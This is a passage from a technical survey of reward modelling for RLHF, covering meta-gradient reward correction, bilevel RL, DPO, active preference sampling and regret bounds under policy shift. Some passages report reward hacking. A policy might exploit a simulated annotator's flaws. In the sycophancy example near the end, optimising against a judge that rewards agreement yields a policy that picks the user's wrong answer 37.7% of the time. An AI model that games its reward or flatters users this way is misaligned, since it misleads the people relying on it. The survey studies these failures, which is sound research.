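| DPO | 80.4% | 8.12 | 39.5% | 71.0% |
| GRPO | 84.3% | 8.58 | 44.5% | 74.8% |
| DAPO | 86.9% | 8.81 | 47.8% | 77.3% |
| GRPO with MeRLa | 90.8% | 9.14 | 53.4% | 81.2% |

On AlpacaEval, the correction added 6.6 points to PPO, 6.5 to GRPO and 3.9 to DAPO. It helped less when the original reward was better. The gain was 4.2 points with a reward model that scores each reasoning step and 3.5 with an ensemble of five specialised reward models.

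These gains are large, but they are weak evidence that training a reward through the policy helps. The main comparison doesn't include a second reward model fitted to the same pairs in the ordinary way, so it can't show whether the special loss matters. In the ablations, removing the Bradley–Terry term, the only one that depends on which response people preferred, lowered the score by about 3.7 points. If those are AlpacaEval points, a correction trained without any preference information would, puzzlingly, still keep over two-fifths of the gain.

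The proof that the correction preserves the optimal policy has a gap. It expresses the correction as a sum of changes in a "potential" from one token to the next. With no discounting, this sum reduces to the potential of the complete response minus the potential of the prompt. Chu treats both as independent of the policy, but the first depends on which response the policy generates. If the potential is zero for every unfinished response, the sum can equal any function of the complete response. Requiring the correction to have this form therefore rules out very little, and the correction can change which response scores highest.

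### DRILL

The closest tested analogue of the one-step meta-gradient is a robotics method that trains a *world model* instead of a reward model. *DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains this network to predict the next video frame after a robot's action. A policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements is trained inside these predicted videos, while a frozen reward model scores its progress. World models for this purpose are usually trained to minimise the error in each pixel, which counts errors in the background as heavily as errors in the robot's grip.

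DRILL's inner problem is one GRPO step on imagined episodes, and its outer objective is the updated policy's return in the target simulator. The full version, DRILL-IMG, estimates the outer gradient from 30 simulator episodes per outer step and backpropagates it through the GRPO step to the world model. Backpropagating to a world model is harder than to a reward model because the world model also changes which episodes the policy experiences, which requires mixed second derivatives. Kang and colleagues truncate the backpropagation after two steps. In two small tasks where they could compute the full meta-gradient, its cosine similarity with the truncated gradient was 0.74 and 0.71.

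A variant, DRILL-VWI, needs no additional simulator episodes. It keeps the pixel error but weights each transition by how often the policy visits that state in imagined rollouts, by the action's GRPO advantage and by the world model's confidence. A weight can be negative, and training then makes the prediction for that transition less accurate. Kang and colleagues prove that the unclipped core of this loss approximates the one-step part of the meta-gradient, with error terms that grow when an action has effects over many steps or when the demonstrations differ from the policy's behavior.

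They tested both versions on five sets of simulated manipulation tasks, with five runs each. The paper analyses LIBERO-Long, the set with long tasks, most closely. WMPO, the standard method, uses pixel error as the loss. RLVR-World rewards the world model for correct predictions. Sim-PPO trains the policy in the simulator, without a world model, on the same number of simulator episodes as DRILL-IMG.

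| Method | Success, average of five sets | Success, LIBERO-Long | Pixel error (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-PPO | 25.5% | 28.5% | – |
| WMPO | 59.4% | 64.2% | 8.4 |
| RLVR-World | 64.7% | 70.8% | 7.2 |
| DRILL-VWI | 69.6% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| DRILL-IMG | 72.5% | 81.3% | 9.8 |
| DRILL-IMG, starting from RLVR-World | 75.5% | 83.9% | 8.6 |

DRILL-IMG beat WMPO by 13.1 points even though its pixel error was 17% higher. Kang and colleagues supported this result by measuring the cosine between the gradient of pixel error and the gradient of the updated policy's return. It was 0.42 for the WMPO world model, so reducing the pixel error further would have tended to lower the return.

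Sim-PPO's poor result doesn't settle whether the trusted signal could train the policy directly. WMPO reached 59.4% with no simulator episodes for training, so most of the gap comes from having a world model fitted to demonstrations. DRILL-VWI captured 10.2 of the 13.1 points without the additional episodes, which leaves an average of 2.9 points for the full meta-gradient. The paper describes no baseline that combines WMPO with direct policy-gradient steps on the simulator episodes.

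The part of the gain that takes little compute may not carry over to reward models. The weights in DRILL-VWI use advantages from a frozen reward model. If a reward model's training were weighted by advantages computed from its own scores, the weights would depend on the same scores the training is supposed to correct, so it would need trusted labels from another source.

The advantage of DRILL-IMG over DRILL-VWI also grew with the length of the imagined episodes. On LIBERO-Long, there was no advantage at 5 steps, and it was 1.8 points at 20, 5.2 at the default of 50 and 8.1 at 200. A reward model that scores a whole response at once has no intermediate rewards or predicted states in which errors can build up, so the case for an elaborate meta-gradient is weaker.

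The experiment shows that the weights need to be updated as the policy changes. When Kang and colleagues froze the DRILL-VWI weights computed for an early policy, average success on three of the task sets dropped from 69.2% to 64.9%, compared with 58.2% for WMPO. Their convergence guarantee covers only the world model's training for a fixed policy, not the joint training of the world model and policy. The main experiment used about 17,000 GPU-hours and ran entirely in simulation.

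### Solving the inner problem to the end

A one-step meta-gradient can miss errors that matter only after many steps. In the four-response example, the one-step derivative with respect to D's score is tiny, but continued optimisation against model 1, which scores D too highly, would make D common. Detecting this error requires an outer objective that depends on the policy at the end of training.

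The general method is the *implicit gradient*, the derivative of the inner optimum, which Wang and colleagues used in their decision-focused work. It requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives. Another difficulty, raised by Shen and colleagues, is that the usual theory assumes the inner problem has a single, well-separated optimum, but a policy's return isn't concave in its parameters. If several policies are optimal, there is no unique derivative.

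Regularisation helps with both difficulties. The KL-regularised objective has a unique optimum, $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\tau}$, and differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi^*(y)=\frac1\tau\Big(\nabla_\phi\hat r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi\hat r\big]\Big).$$

No second derivatives appear. Now let the outer objective be the average true reward minus the same KL penalty. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ and simplifying gives

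$$\nabla_\phi F=-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[(e(y)-\bar e)\,\nabla_\phi\hat r(y)\big],$$

where $e$ is the reward error and $\bar e$ its average under $\pi^*$. Apart from the factor $1/\tau$, this is the gradient step that an ordinary least-squares fit would take to reduce the variance of the errors, with responses drawn from $\pi^*$. So when the policy can reach the optimum, solving the whole two-level problem amounts to fitting the reward model on responses from the policy that the reward model itself would produce.

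With model 1 and $\tau=0.1$, that policy gives D 34% of the time. The derivative of $F$ is −2.26 with respect to D's score, 1.77 for B's, 0.48 for A's, and close to zero for C's. The main error to correct is now the one in D's score, which the calculation for one small step left out.

Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, derive the same kind of formula for multi-step tasks, with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. They replace $\hat r$ with the long-term reward of each action and show how to estimate its derivative by summing reward gradients along sampled episodes. Their algorithm, SoBiRL, still has to bring the policy close to its optimum before each reward model update.

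*Penalty methods* avoid differentiating the optimum at all. Shen and colleagues optimise the policy and the reward model together, and add a penalty for how far the policy falls short of the best achievable score:

$$\min_{\phi,\theta}\; f(\phi,\theta)+\lambda\Big(\max_{\theta'}J_\phi(\theta')-J_\phi(\theta)\Big),$$

where $f$ is the outer loss. For the penalty term, the gradient with respect to $\phi$ is $\lambda$ times the average of $\nabla_\phi\hat r$ over responses from the best policy for the current scores, minus its average over responses from the policy being trained. A descent step therefore lowers the scores of responses that full optimisation would produce and raises those of responses the policy gives now. Only first derivatives are necessary, but each iteration needs a nearly optimal policy to compare with. A smaller tolerated shortfall also requires a larger $\lambda$, and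 the number of iterations grows in proportion to $\lambda$.

If $f$ is the negative of the true return, the policy in this method follows the true gradient plus $\lambda$ times the reward model's gradient. The trusted labels then train the policy directly, much as in the hybrid gradient of Benslimane and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues compared these methods on Atari games and simulated robots, using preference labels generated from the true score. Each method collected 3,000 pairs of episodes for comparison. The alternating method, from 2017, switches between fitting the reward model to comparisons and training the policy, without passing any gradient between them. HPGD is another method that follows the gradient of the outer objective. The table shows average true returns over five runs.

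| Method | BeamRider | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 6,125 | 562 | 3,467 | 2,389 |
| Penalty method | 6,798 | 651 | 4,023 | 2,258 |
| HPGD | 7,504 | 728 | 3,976 | 2,488 |
| SoBiRL | 8,460 | 747 | 4,284 | 2,996 |
| Trained on the true reward | 9,780 | 891 | 5,770 | 4,553 |

Accounting for the policy's response usually helped. How much it helped is less certain, because returns in BeamRider varied by about 2,000 between runs of SoBiRL. In Space Invaders and Hopper, SoBiRL and HPGD performed almost equally well.

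In BeamRider, SoBiRL's reward model predicted preferences with about 54% accuracy, compared with 85% for the alternating method, yet SoBiRL's policy achieved a higher return. This is odd because the outer objective measured how well the reward model fit preferences on the policy's own episodes and didn't include the true return. Yang and colleagues suggest that the indirect part of the gradient makes the reward model explore scores that lead to better policies. A stronger policy may also produce episodes of more similar quality, which are harder to rank. In either case, the result is a reason not to judge such a reward model by its accuracy.

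There is less evidence for language models. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a language model learns from comparisons to write positive tweets. Standard RLHF, which fits the reward model once and then freezes it, did substantially worse than the two-level method. The policy and the reward model were both transformers with only four layers. The theory is also still developing. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that an earlier penalty-based algorithm only approximates the outer gradient. As a result, it needs a number of samples proportional to $\epsilon^{-3}$ to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes eight times as many samples. The paper proposes a method that avoids this approximation and doesn't use second derivatives.

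### When the policy is its own reward model

The closed form for $\pi^*$ also makes it possible to drop the reward model. Solving it for the score gives

$$\hat r(y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\tau\log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inserts the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on it:

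$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

The scaled log-ratio is the policy's *implicit reward*. With $\tau=0.1$, doubling a response's probability relative to the frozen copy raises its implicit reward by 0.07. The policy is always the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so the inner problem is solved at every step and only one loss is left to minimize.

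DPO uses stored comparisons and weights each one equally, like the ordinary reward-model fit, so it does not concentrate accuracy where errors would change the policy update. Shen and colleagues show that, with single-step responses and a tabular policy, their two-level version of RLHF reduces to the DPO loss, except that the pairs come from the current policy.

The online method SAIL keeps that difference. It uses the closed form to reduce the two-level problem to a single loss, but it averages over responses sampled from the policy during training. Since the policy now affects both the loss $\ell$ and the data, the gradient has two terms:

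$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\,(s(y)+s(y'))\big].$$

The first term is the DPO gradient on the policy's own responses. The second term makes high-loss pairs less likely, which brings back the incentive to generate pairs that are easy to judge.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend both approaches to ranked lists of responses and to unreliable rankings. They assume a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalisation. The loss is then convex for stored lists, and training approaches its global minimum, but when the lists are sampled from the current policy the loss is no longer convex, and they prove only that training approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

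## Collecting labels that inform the update

A developer can also keep the Bradley–Terry loss and change which responses people compare. The loss averages over these comparisons, so the choice of pairs determines where the reward model has to be accurate and the direction in which training moves its parameters.

Research on simulated robots showed early on that a label can improve a reward model without helping the policy. A common approach was to train several reward models and request comparisons of the clips on which they disagreed most, but this often worked little better than picking clips at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a likely reason in a simple task where an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. The chosen clips typically showed behaviour that the current policy rarely produced, a problem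 they called *query–policy misalignment*. They instead drew clips at random from the agent's most recent attempts, usually the last ten. Combined with two other changes to training, this beat two established methods on six simulated movement tasks with the same number of labels. Drawing a fifth or a half of the clips from the agent's whole history made the results worse. All the labels came from a script with access to the true reward.

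A language model can avoid this problem by writing two new responses for every label. But even then, the Bradley–Terry loss can push the policy in the wrong direction.

### Why fresh pairs can still mislead

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, analyse the mismatch for DPO, where the policy's implicit reward $\hat r$ takes the place of a reward model's score. Let $J$ be the average true reward minus the KL penalty. For two independent responses $y$ and $y'$ from the current policy, write $\Delta$ for the true reward of $y$ minus that of $y'$, and $\hat\Delta$ for the same difference in implicit reward. The gradient that the policy should follow is

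$$\nabla J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta-\hat\Delta)\,(s(y)-s(y'))\big].$$

If people compare these same pairs, a descent step on the Bradley–Terry loss follows

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}=\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(\Delta)-\sigma(\hat\Delta))\,(s(y)-s(y'))\big].$$

Apart from a constant factor, the only difference is that the objective uses the error in the reward gap, while the loss uses the error in the predicted preference probability. For small errors, the error in the probability is roughly $\sigma'(\hat\Delta)(\Delta-\hat\Delta)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is 0.25 when the predicted gap is zero and 0.045 when it is 3. The same error in the gap therefore produces an error in the probability about 5.5 times smaller when the policy's predicted gap is 3 than when it is zero.

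In one example, a tabular policy gives three responses, E, F and G, equal probability. Their true rewards are 3.3, 3.2 and 0, and their implicit rewards are 3, 3 and 0. The table shows the change each gradient would make to the three logits, scaled to a length of one.

| | E | F | G | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objective | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.77 | 1 |
| Bradley–Terry loss, both responses from the policy | 0.82 | −0.37 | −0.45 | 0.79 |

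The policy underrates F by 0.2 relative to G and overrates it by 0.1 relative to E. The error relative to G is larger, so the true gradient raises F. But the flat part of the sigmoid shrinks that error below the error relative to E, so the loss lowers F.

### Cancelling the slope

The remedy is to compare widely separated pairs more often. If each pair comes up with a probability proportional to $\pi(y)\,\pi(y')/\sigma'(\hat\Delta)$, the slope cancels. This is easier to arrange than it looks, because

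$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\hat\Delta)}=2+e^{\hat\Delta}+e^{-\hat\Delta},$$

and each term corresponds to a way of drawing a pair. The 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from the current policy. Since $e^{\hat\Delta}=e^{\hat r(y)}e^{-\hat r(y')}$, the next term corresponds to drawing $y$ from an optimistic version of the policy, $\pi^+\propto\pi e^{\hat r}$, which favours responses with a high implicit reward, and $y'$ from a conservative version, $\pi^-\propto\pi e^{-\hat r}$, which favours those with a low one. The last term swaps the two roles.

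Feng and colleagues call the resulting scheme T-PILAF, short for theoretically grounded policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback. For each prompt, let $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ be the averages of $e^{\hat r}$ and $e^{-\hat r}$ over the policy's responses.

1. With probability $Z^+Z^-/(1+Z^+Z^-)$, draw one response from $\pi^+$ and the other from $\pi^-$. Otherwise, draw both from the current policy.
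2. Ask the annotator which response is better.
3. Multiply the prompt's loss by $1+Z^+Z^-$, divided by the average of that quantity over all prompts, $\bar Z$.

In the example, T-PILAF uses the optimistic and conservative versions for 83% of pairs. Comparisons of E with G and of F with G each rise from 22% to 41% of all pairs, while comparisons of E with F fall from 22% to 7%. The cosine with the true gradient rises from 0.79 to more than 0.999. The gradient is also less noisy, so reducing the noise to the length of the gradient takes about 840 comparisons, compared with about 1,420 with ordinary sampling. Part of this difference comes from drawing fewer pairs of identical responses, which are rare in a language model anyway.

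The general result is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\tau}{\bar Z}\,\nabla J+T_2,$$

so a descent step on the loss is an ascent step on the true objective, up to a scale factor and an error $T_2$. Feng and colleagues bound the length of $T_2$ by a constant times the average squared error in the predicted gaps. It is therefore small when the implicit reward is nearly right. Early in training it may not be, and the constant grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* derives a similar result and warns that large rewards or a poor fit can slow convergence or even make training diverge. It also proves that if the policy class doesn't contain the optimal policy, online DPO with this sampler can still do worse than RLHF with a separate, accurate reward model.

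Feng and colleagues extend T-PILAF to separate reward models in an appendix, though their experiments cover only DPO. The extension assumes that the policy is the exact KL-regularised optimum for the reward model's scores. Under this assumption, the Bradley–Terry gradient for the reward model's parameters points in a direction that increases the true objective, again up to a second-order error. With this sampling, the Bradley–Terry loss behaves like a least-squares fit on the policy's own responses, and solving the two-level problem fully amounts to the same kind of fit.

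### Precision where the objective is sensitive

Feng and colleagues also prove a bound on how much label noise affects the estimated parameters. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the true reward. As the number of labels $n$ grows, the estimates scatter around that setting with a covariance of at most a constant times $\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the implicit reward's gradient over responses from the optimal policy. The Hessian of $J$ at the optimum is $-\Sigma/\tau$, so the bound is tightest in the directions where a parameter error would lower the objective most.

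For any sampling rule, the information in a comparison is the variance of its label times the outer product of the difference between the two responses' gradients. The variance is largest when the responses are about equally good, because the annotator's choice is hardest to predict. The gradient difference is large when the responses would move the parameters in very different directions. T-PILAF compares responses of very different quality more often, which lowers the label variance. The extra sampling of these pairs exactly offsets their lower variance only if the predicted gaps in quality are correct, so this result best describes the end of training.

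The theory implies that the shortfall in the objective shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of labels. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a few hundred thousand labels, that ratio is far above one, so the formula is of little use for predicting a real run. Choosing what to fit may also matter more than choosing which pairs to label. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* constructs a task where the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. On that task, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a separate reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of roughly $k\log d/n$.

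### The version that runs on a language model

Computing $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ for every prompt would take many samples, and $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are defined over whole responses while a language model writes one token at a time. PILAF, the practical version, makes three simplifications:

- It replaces $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ with 1, so a fair coin decides between the two ways of drawing a pair.
- It applies the definitions of $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ to each token. With $\tau=0.1$, the optimistic version uses 1.1 times the policy's logits minus 0.1 times the frozen copy's, and the conservative version uses 0.9 times the policy's logits plus 0.1 times the frozen copy's.
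- It drops the prompt weights and trains with the ordinary DPO loss.

Feng and colleagues justify the fair coin by noting that $e^{\hat r}$ is close to 1 when $\tau$ is small enough. How small $\tau$ must be depends on how far the policy has moved. One of their trained policies reached a KL divergence of 25 with $\tau=0.1$, so its implicit reward averaged 2.5, and $e^{2.5}$ is about 12. However, a shift in implicit reward shared by all responses cancels in the product $Z^+Z^-$, so only the spread of the implicit rewards matters. In the three-response example, the spread is wide, and the correct probability is 83% rather than the fair coin's 50%. Even so, the fair coin raises the cosine from 0.79 to 0.97, though the loss still lowers F slightly.

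PILAF has no new settings to tune. Half the pairs require running the frozen copy as well as the policy, so sampling a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation on average. Each pair still needs only one preference label.

### Results with a simulated annotator

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness with 161,000 training prompts. They then used a public reward model of the same size, from the Skywork series, in place of annotators. For each pair of responses, it provided only a preference, sampled according to the Bradley–Terry model.

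They tested PILAF in two settings, iterative DPO and online DPO. In iterative DPO, the policy generates responses to all the prompts, the simulated annotator labels them, and the policy is then trained on those labels. They compared the methods in the second round because in the first round the policy is identical to the frozen copy, which makes PILAF the same as ordinary sampling. In online DPO, responses are sampled and labelled at every training step. Best-of-8 samples eight responses and compares the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. The hybrid method compares a response from the policy with one from the frozen copy and modifies the loss.

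| Method | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. (The paper prints −8.96 for the hybrid method's online objective, which doesn't match the reward and KL figures it reports for that method.) PILAF has the best objective in both settings. Most of its lead over ordinary sampling comes from a lower KL divergence, which accounts for 1.0 of the 1.4 points in the iterative setting and 0.6 of the 0.7 points online. The lead was larger when training started from a policy that had overfitted an old dataset, where PILAF reached −6.19,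 compared with −7.28 for best-of-8 and −7.93 for ordinary sampling.

In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training. Feng and colleagues put the saving in annotation and computation at over 40% in their introduction and around 40% in their results. They read this figure off a training curve and did not run PILAF with fewer labels, so the saving in training steps is better supported than the saving in annotation. All the labels for a round are collected before training on them begins, and the appendix gives the training length as two epochs. If that means two passes over the same labels, a run stopped after 60% of its steps would still have used every label.

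Using a simulated annotator leaves several things untested. The annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the theory's central assumption holds by construction. It is itself a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, so its preferences may be easier for the policy to represent than people's preferences. It also scores the final policies, so a policy that exploited its flaws would look like an improvement.

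Human preferences may not fit any set of scores. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and allows any table of pairwise preference probabilities to study how the sampling distribution affects the learned policy. Suppose people prefer E to F, F to G, and G to E, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the responses equal scores. If most comparisons are between E and F, it gives E a higher score than F. The choice of pairs then changes which policy DPO learns, as well as how quickly it learns.

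### Selecting by uncertainty and influence

PILAF chooses pairs by their predicted gap and ignores how likely the prediction is to be wrong. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, look for responses on which the reward model is unsure and which also matter to the policy's training. These correspond to the two factors in the gradient error, the reward error and the score function. Their method, uncertainty-gradient data augmentation (UGDA), works on responses that the policy has already written during training:

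1. Train three reward models, each a small adapter on the same language model, and train the policy with PPO on their average score. Save every response.
2. Keep the half of the responses on which the three scores vary most.
3. For each of these, compute the gradient of a training step on that response, compress it by random projection and compare its direction with the gradient on a validation set of good responses. Keep the half that agree best, which leaves a quarter of the original responses.
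4. Have GPT-4 rate these responses from 1 to 5, convert the ratings to each reward model's own scale, and refit the reward models by least squares. Then train the policy further.

UGDA's gradient comparison is closely related to the one-step meta-gradient, but UGDA uses it to choose which responses to label, not to change their scores. It also keeps only responses whose training step agrees with the validation gradient. It ranks responses last when a reward error pushes the policy against that gradient, even though such errors would do more harm.

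Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma policy on the HH dataset and scored its responses with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. Most of the alternatives also received GPT-4 ratings for a random quarter of the responses. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, UGDA averaged 0.83 on helpfulness and 0.80 on harmlessness, compared with 0.69 and 0.61 for the best alternative. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, it averaged 0.91 and 0.88, compared with 0.79 and 0.80. Selecting by uncertainty alone or gradient alone gave worse results than using both.

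Sun and colleagues measure these gains at a fixed number of labels, not how many labels UGDA would save. The gains also depend on the two selection thresholds. When these varied between 0.3 and 0.7, the helpfulness score with the smaller reward models ranged from 0.43 to 0.80, which is wider than the gap between the methods. The validation set consisted of preferred responses from the dataset's two test sets, which were also used for evaluation, and this overlap may have favoured UGDA. GPT-4 is a more plausible substitute for people than a reward model, since its ratings matched those of human labellers in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the rating.

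### Exploring while the policy trains

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest reduction in the number of labels needed. Their method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, so each new comparison is between responses from a nearly current policy. The policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt. For each of the 120 possible pairs, 100 small networks that share one language model's internal representation each predict the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The annotator compares the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the networks.

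Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a preference between them would teach the reward model almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

This rule measures uncertainty about which of two responses is preferred, not about each response's score. It therefore doesn't select pairs because of an error that all the responses to a prompt share, or because the exact size of a large gap between two scores is uncertain. Choosing by disagreement had failed in the robot tasks partly because the clips came from the agent's whole history, whereas here every candidate comes from the current policy. However, the rule doesn't use the score function, so it can select a pair whose label would barely change the policy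 update.

The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human choices, simulated the annotator. The 9-billion-parameter reward model may not be able to fully represent this simulator's preferences, so the test is harder than one with an annotator the size of the policy. The same simulator judged the trained policy's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

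With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. In the standard version, the starting model wrote all the responses that the annotator compared. Choosing informative pairs accounts for only part of the reduction in labels, because an online version that picked two of the sixteen responses at random also did much better than standard RLHF, though not as well as the full method. The online versions also relied on a small positive number added to every reinforcement signal. Without it, performance collapsed after a while unless the learning rate was lowered.

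Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to grow to a factor of 1,000 once their method has used a million labels. They got this number by fitting a curve to each method's win rates and extending the one for standard RLHF to a billion labels, about 5,000 times as many as the experiments used. The measured results do suggest that adaptive collection can make returns diminish less steeply than Aouad and colleagues found, since their finding applied to comparisons chosen without any knowledge of the rewards.

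## How a changing policy makes the reward model out of date

Standard RLHF fits the reward model once, on the starting policy's responses. As the policy changes, a reward model that was a good guide for training can become a bad one, even though its scores stay the same.

This happens to model 1 of the four-response example, whose only error is scoring D, the worst response, 1.0 instead of 0. Suppose training has moved the policy's probabilities from 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.35. The average true reward is now $0.2\times0.5+0.4\times0.7+0.05\times0.2=0.39$, and model 1's average score is 0.74.

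| | A | B | C | D | Cosine now | Cosine before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 | | |
| True gradient | 0.0220 | 0.1240 | −0.0095 | −0.1365 | | |
| Gradient with model 1 | −0.0480 | −0.0160 | −0.0270 | 0.0910 | −0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gradient with model 2 | 0.0460 | 0.0920 | −0.0085 | −0.1295 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

A small step that follows model 1 now lowers the true reward. The model's error on D is still exactly 1.0, but D is 35 times as common, so the gradient error has grown from 0.012 to 0.277, which is longer than the true gradient (0.186). Model 2 has become a good guide because the most valuable change is now to make D rare, and model 2 scores D correctly even though it doesn't distinguish A from B.

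D can do harm even when it is less common than this. If D gains probability while A, B and C keep the same proportions relative to each other, model 1's cosine reaches zero when D makes up about 10% of the responses.

### Low error before training, high regret after it

Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied this problem in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). As Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama summarise the result in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model with small training error can lead to a policy with large regret under distribution shift.

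A bound that Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to post-train on a surrogate* helps to show when this can happen. They assume that training reaches the exact KL-regularised optimum. Let $J$ be the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi^*_r$ and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ be the optimal policies for the true reward and for the reward model. If the labelled responses come from a distribution $\rho$, then

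$$J(\pi^*_r)-J(\pi^*_{\hat r})\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\tau}\;C\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(\hat r-r).$$

The variance is the reward model's error on the labelled responses, ignoring any constant shift. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability after optimisation to its probability under $\rho$, across both optimal policies and the optimal policies for rewards in between. For model 1 with $\tau=0.1$, the variance is only 0.0099, but optimisation makes D 34 times as common, so the bound is 1.7. The actual regret is 0.30, because optimising against model 1 lowers $J$ from 0.53 to 0.30, while optimising against the true reward would have raised it to 0.60.

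For a fixed penalty and bounded rewards, a small enough error guarantees a small regret. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $e^{1/\tau}$ times as common. With $\tau=0.1$ that factor is about 22,000, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.01 requires a variance below $10^{-7}$.

No level of error is safe for every KL penalty. At the optimum for model 1, D becomes more common than B once $\tau$ falls below about 0.088. If D's initial probability were one in a million instead of 1%, the mean squared error on the first policy's responses would be 10,000 times smaller, but the threshold would fall only to 0.024. A stronger KL penalty makes a given error safer, but it can't make a low training error sufficient by itself.

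Dandapanthula and colleagues also measured such a failure. A language model answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer, and a second model, the judge, rewarded agreement with the user. The first model chose the user's wrong answer only 3.1% of the time, so a sample of its answers contained few that the judge overrated. The optimal policy for the judge's scores with $\tau=0.25$ chose the wrong answer 37.7% of the time. The researchers allowed only two answers per question, so they could calculate this policy exactly instead of training towards it.

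Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the reward model's average error under a given new policy. The average is at most the root-mean-square error on the training responses times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ measures the distance between the two distributions, and

$$1+\chi^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

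In the example this sum is $0.07+0.53+0.03+12.25=12.88$, so the factor is 3.6. For model 1 the bound is 0.36, very close to the actual average error of 0.35. For model 2 the bound is 0.34, but the actual average error is −0.02. The distance the policy has moved limits how large the average error can be, but it doesn't show which of the two reward models has gone out of date.

### Why unlimited data may not help

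If model 1 can represent the true reward, more comparisons from the first policy can correct it, because some of them will eventually include D. Ackermann and colleagues consider a *misspecified* reward model, which cannot match people's preferences exactly with any parameter setting. Such a model always has some error, and training puts that error where it adds least to the average loss.

That average runs over the first policy's responses. As the number of comparisons grows, the fit approaches the best approximation for those responses. An update changes the policy's responses, and other parameters would usually fit the new ones better. Adding more comparisons from the first policy won't make the fit converge to those parameters. Statisticians call such an estimate *inconsistent*, and the policy gradient computed from it is generally inconsistent too.

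Suppose a reward model's score is a constant plus a slope times the response's length, and the lengths of C, A, B and D are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A least-squares fit to unlimited exact ratings of the first policy's responses gives a slope of +0.19, because B is both longer and better than A, and D is too rare to affect the fit much. The policy gradient computed with this reward model has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the true gradient.

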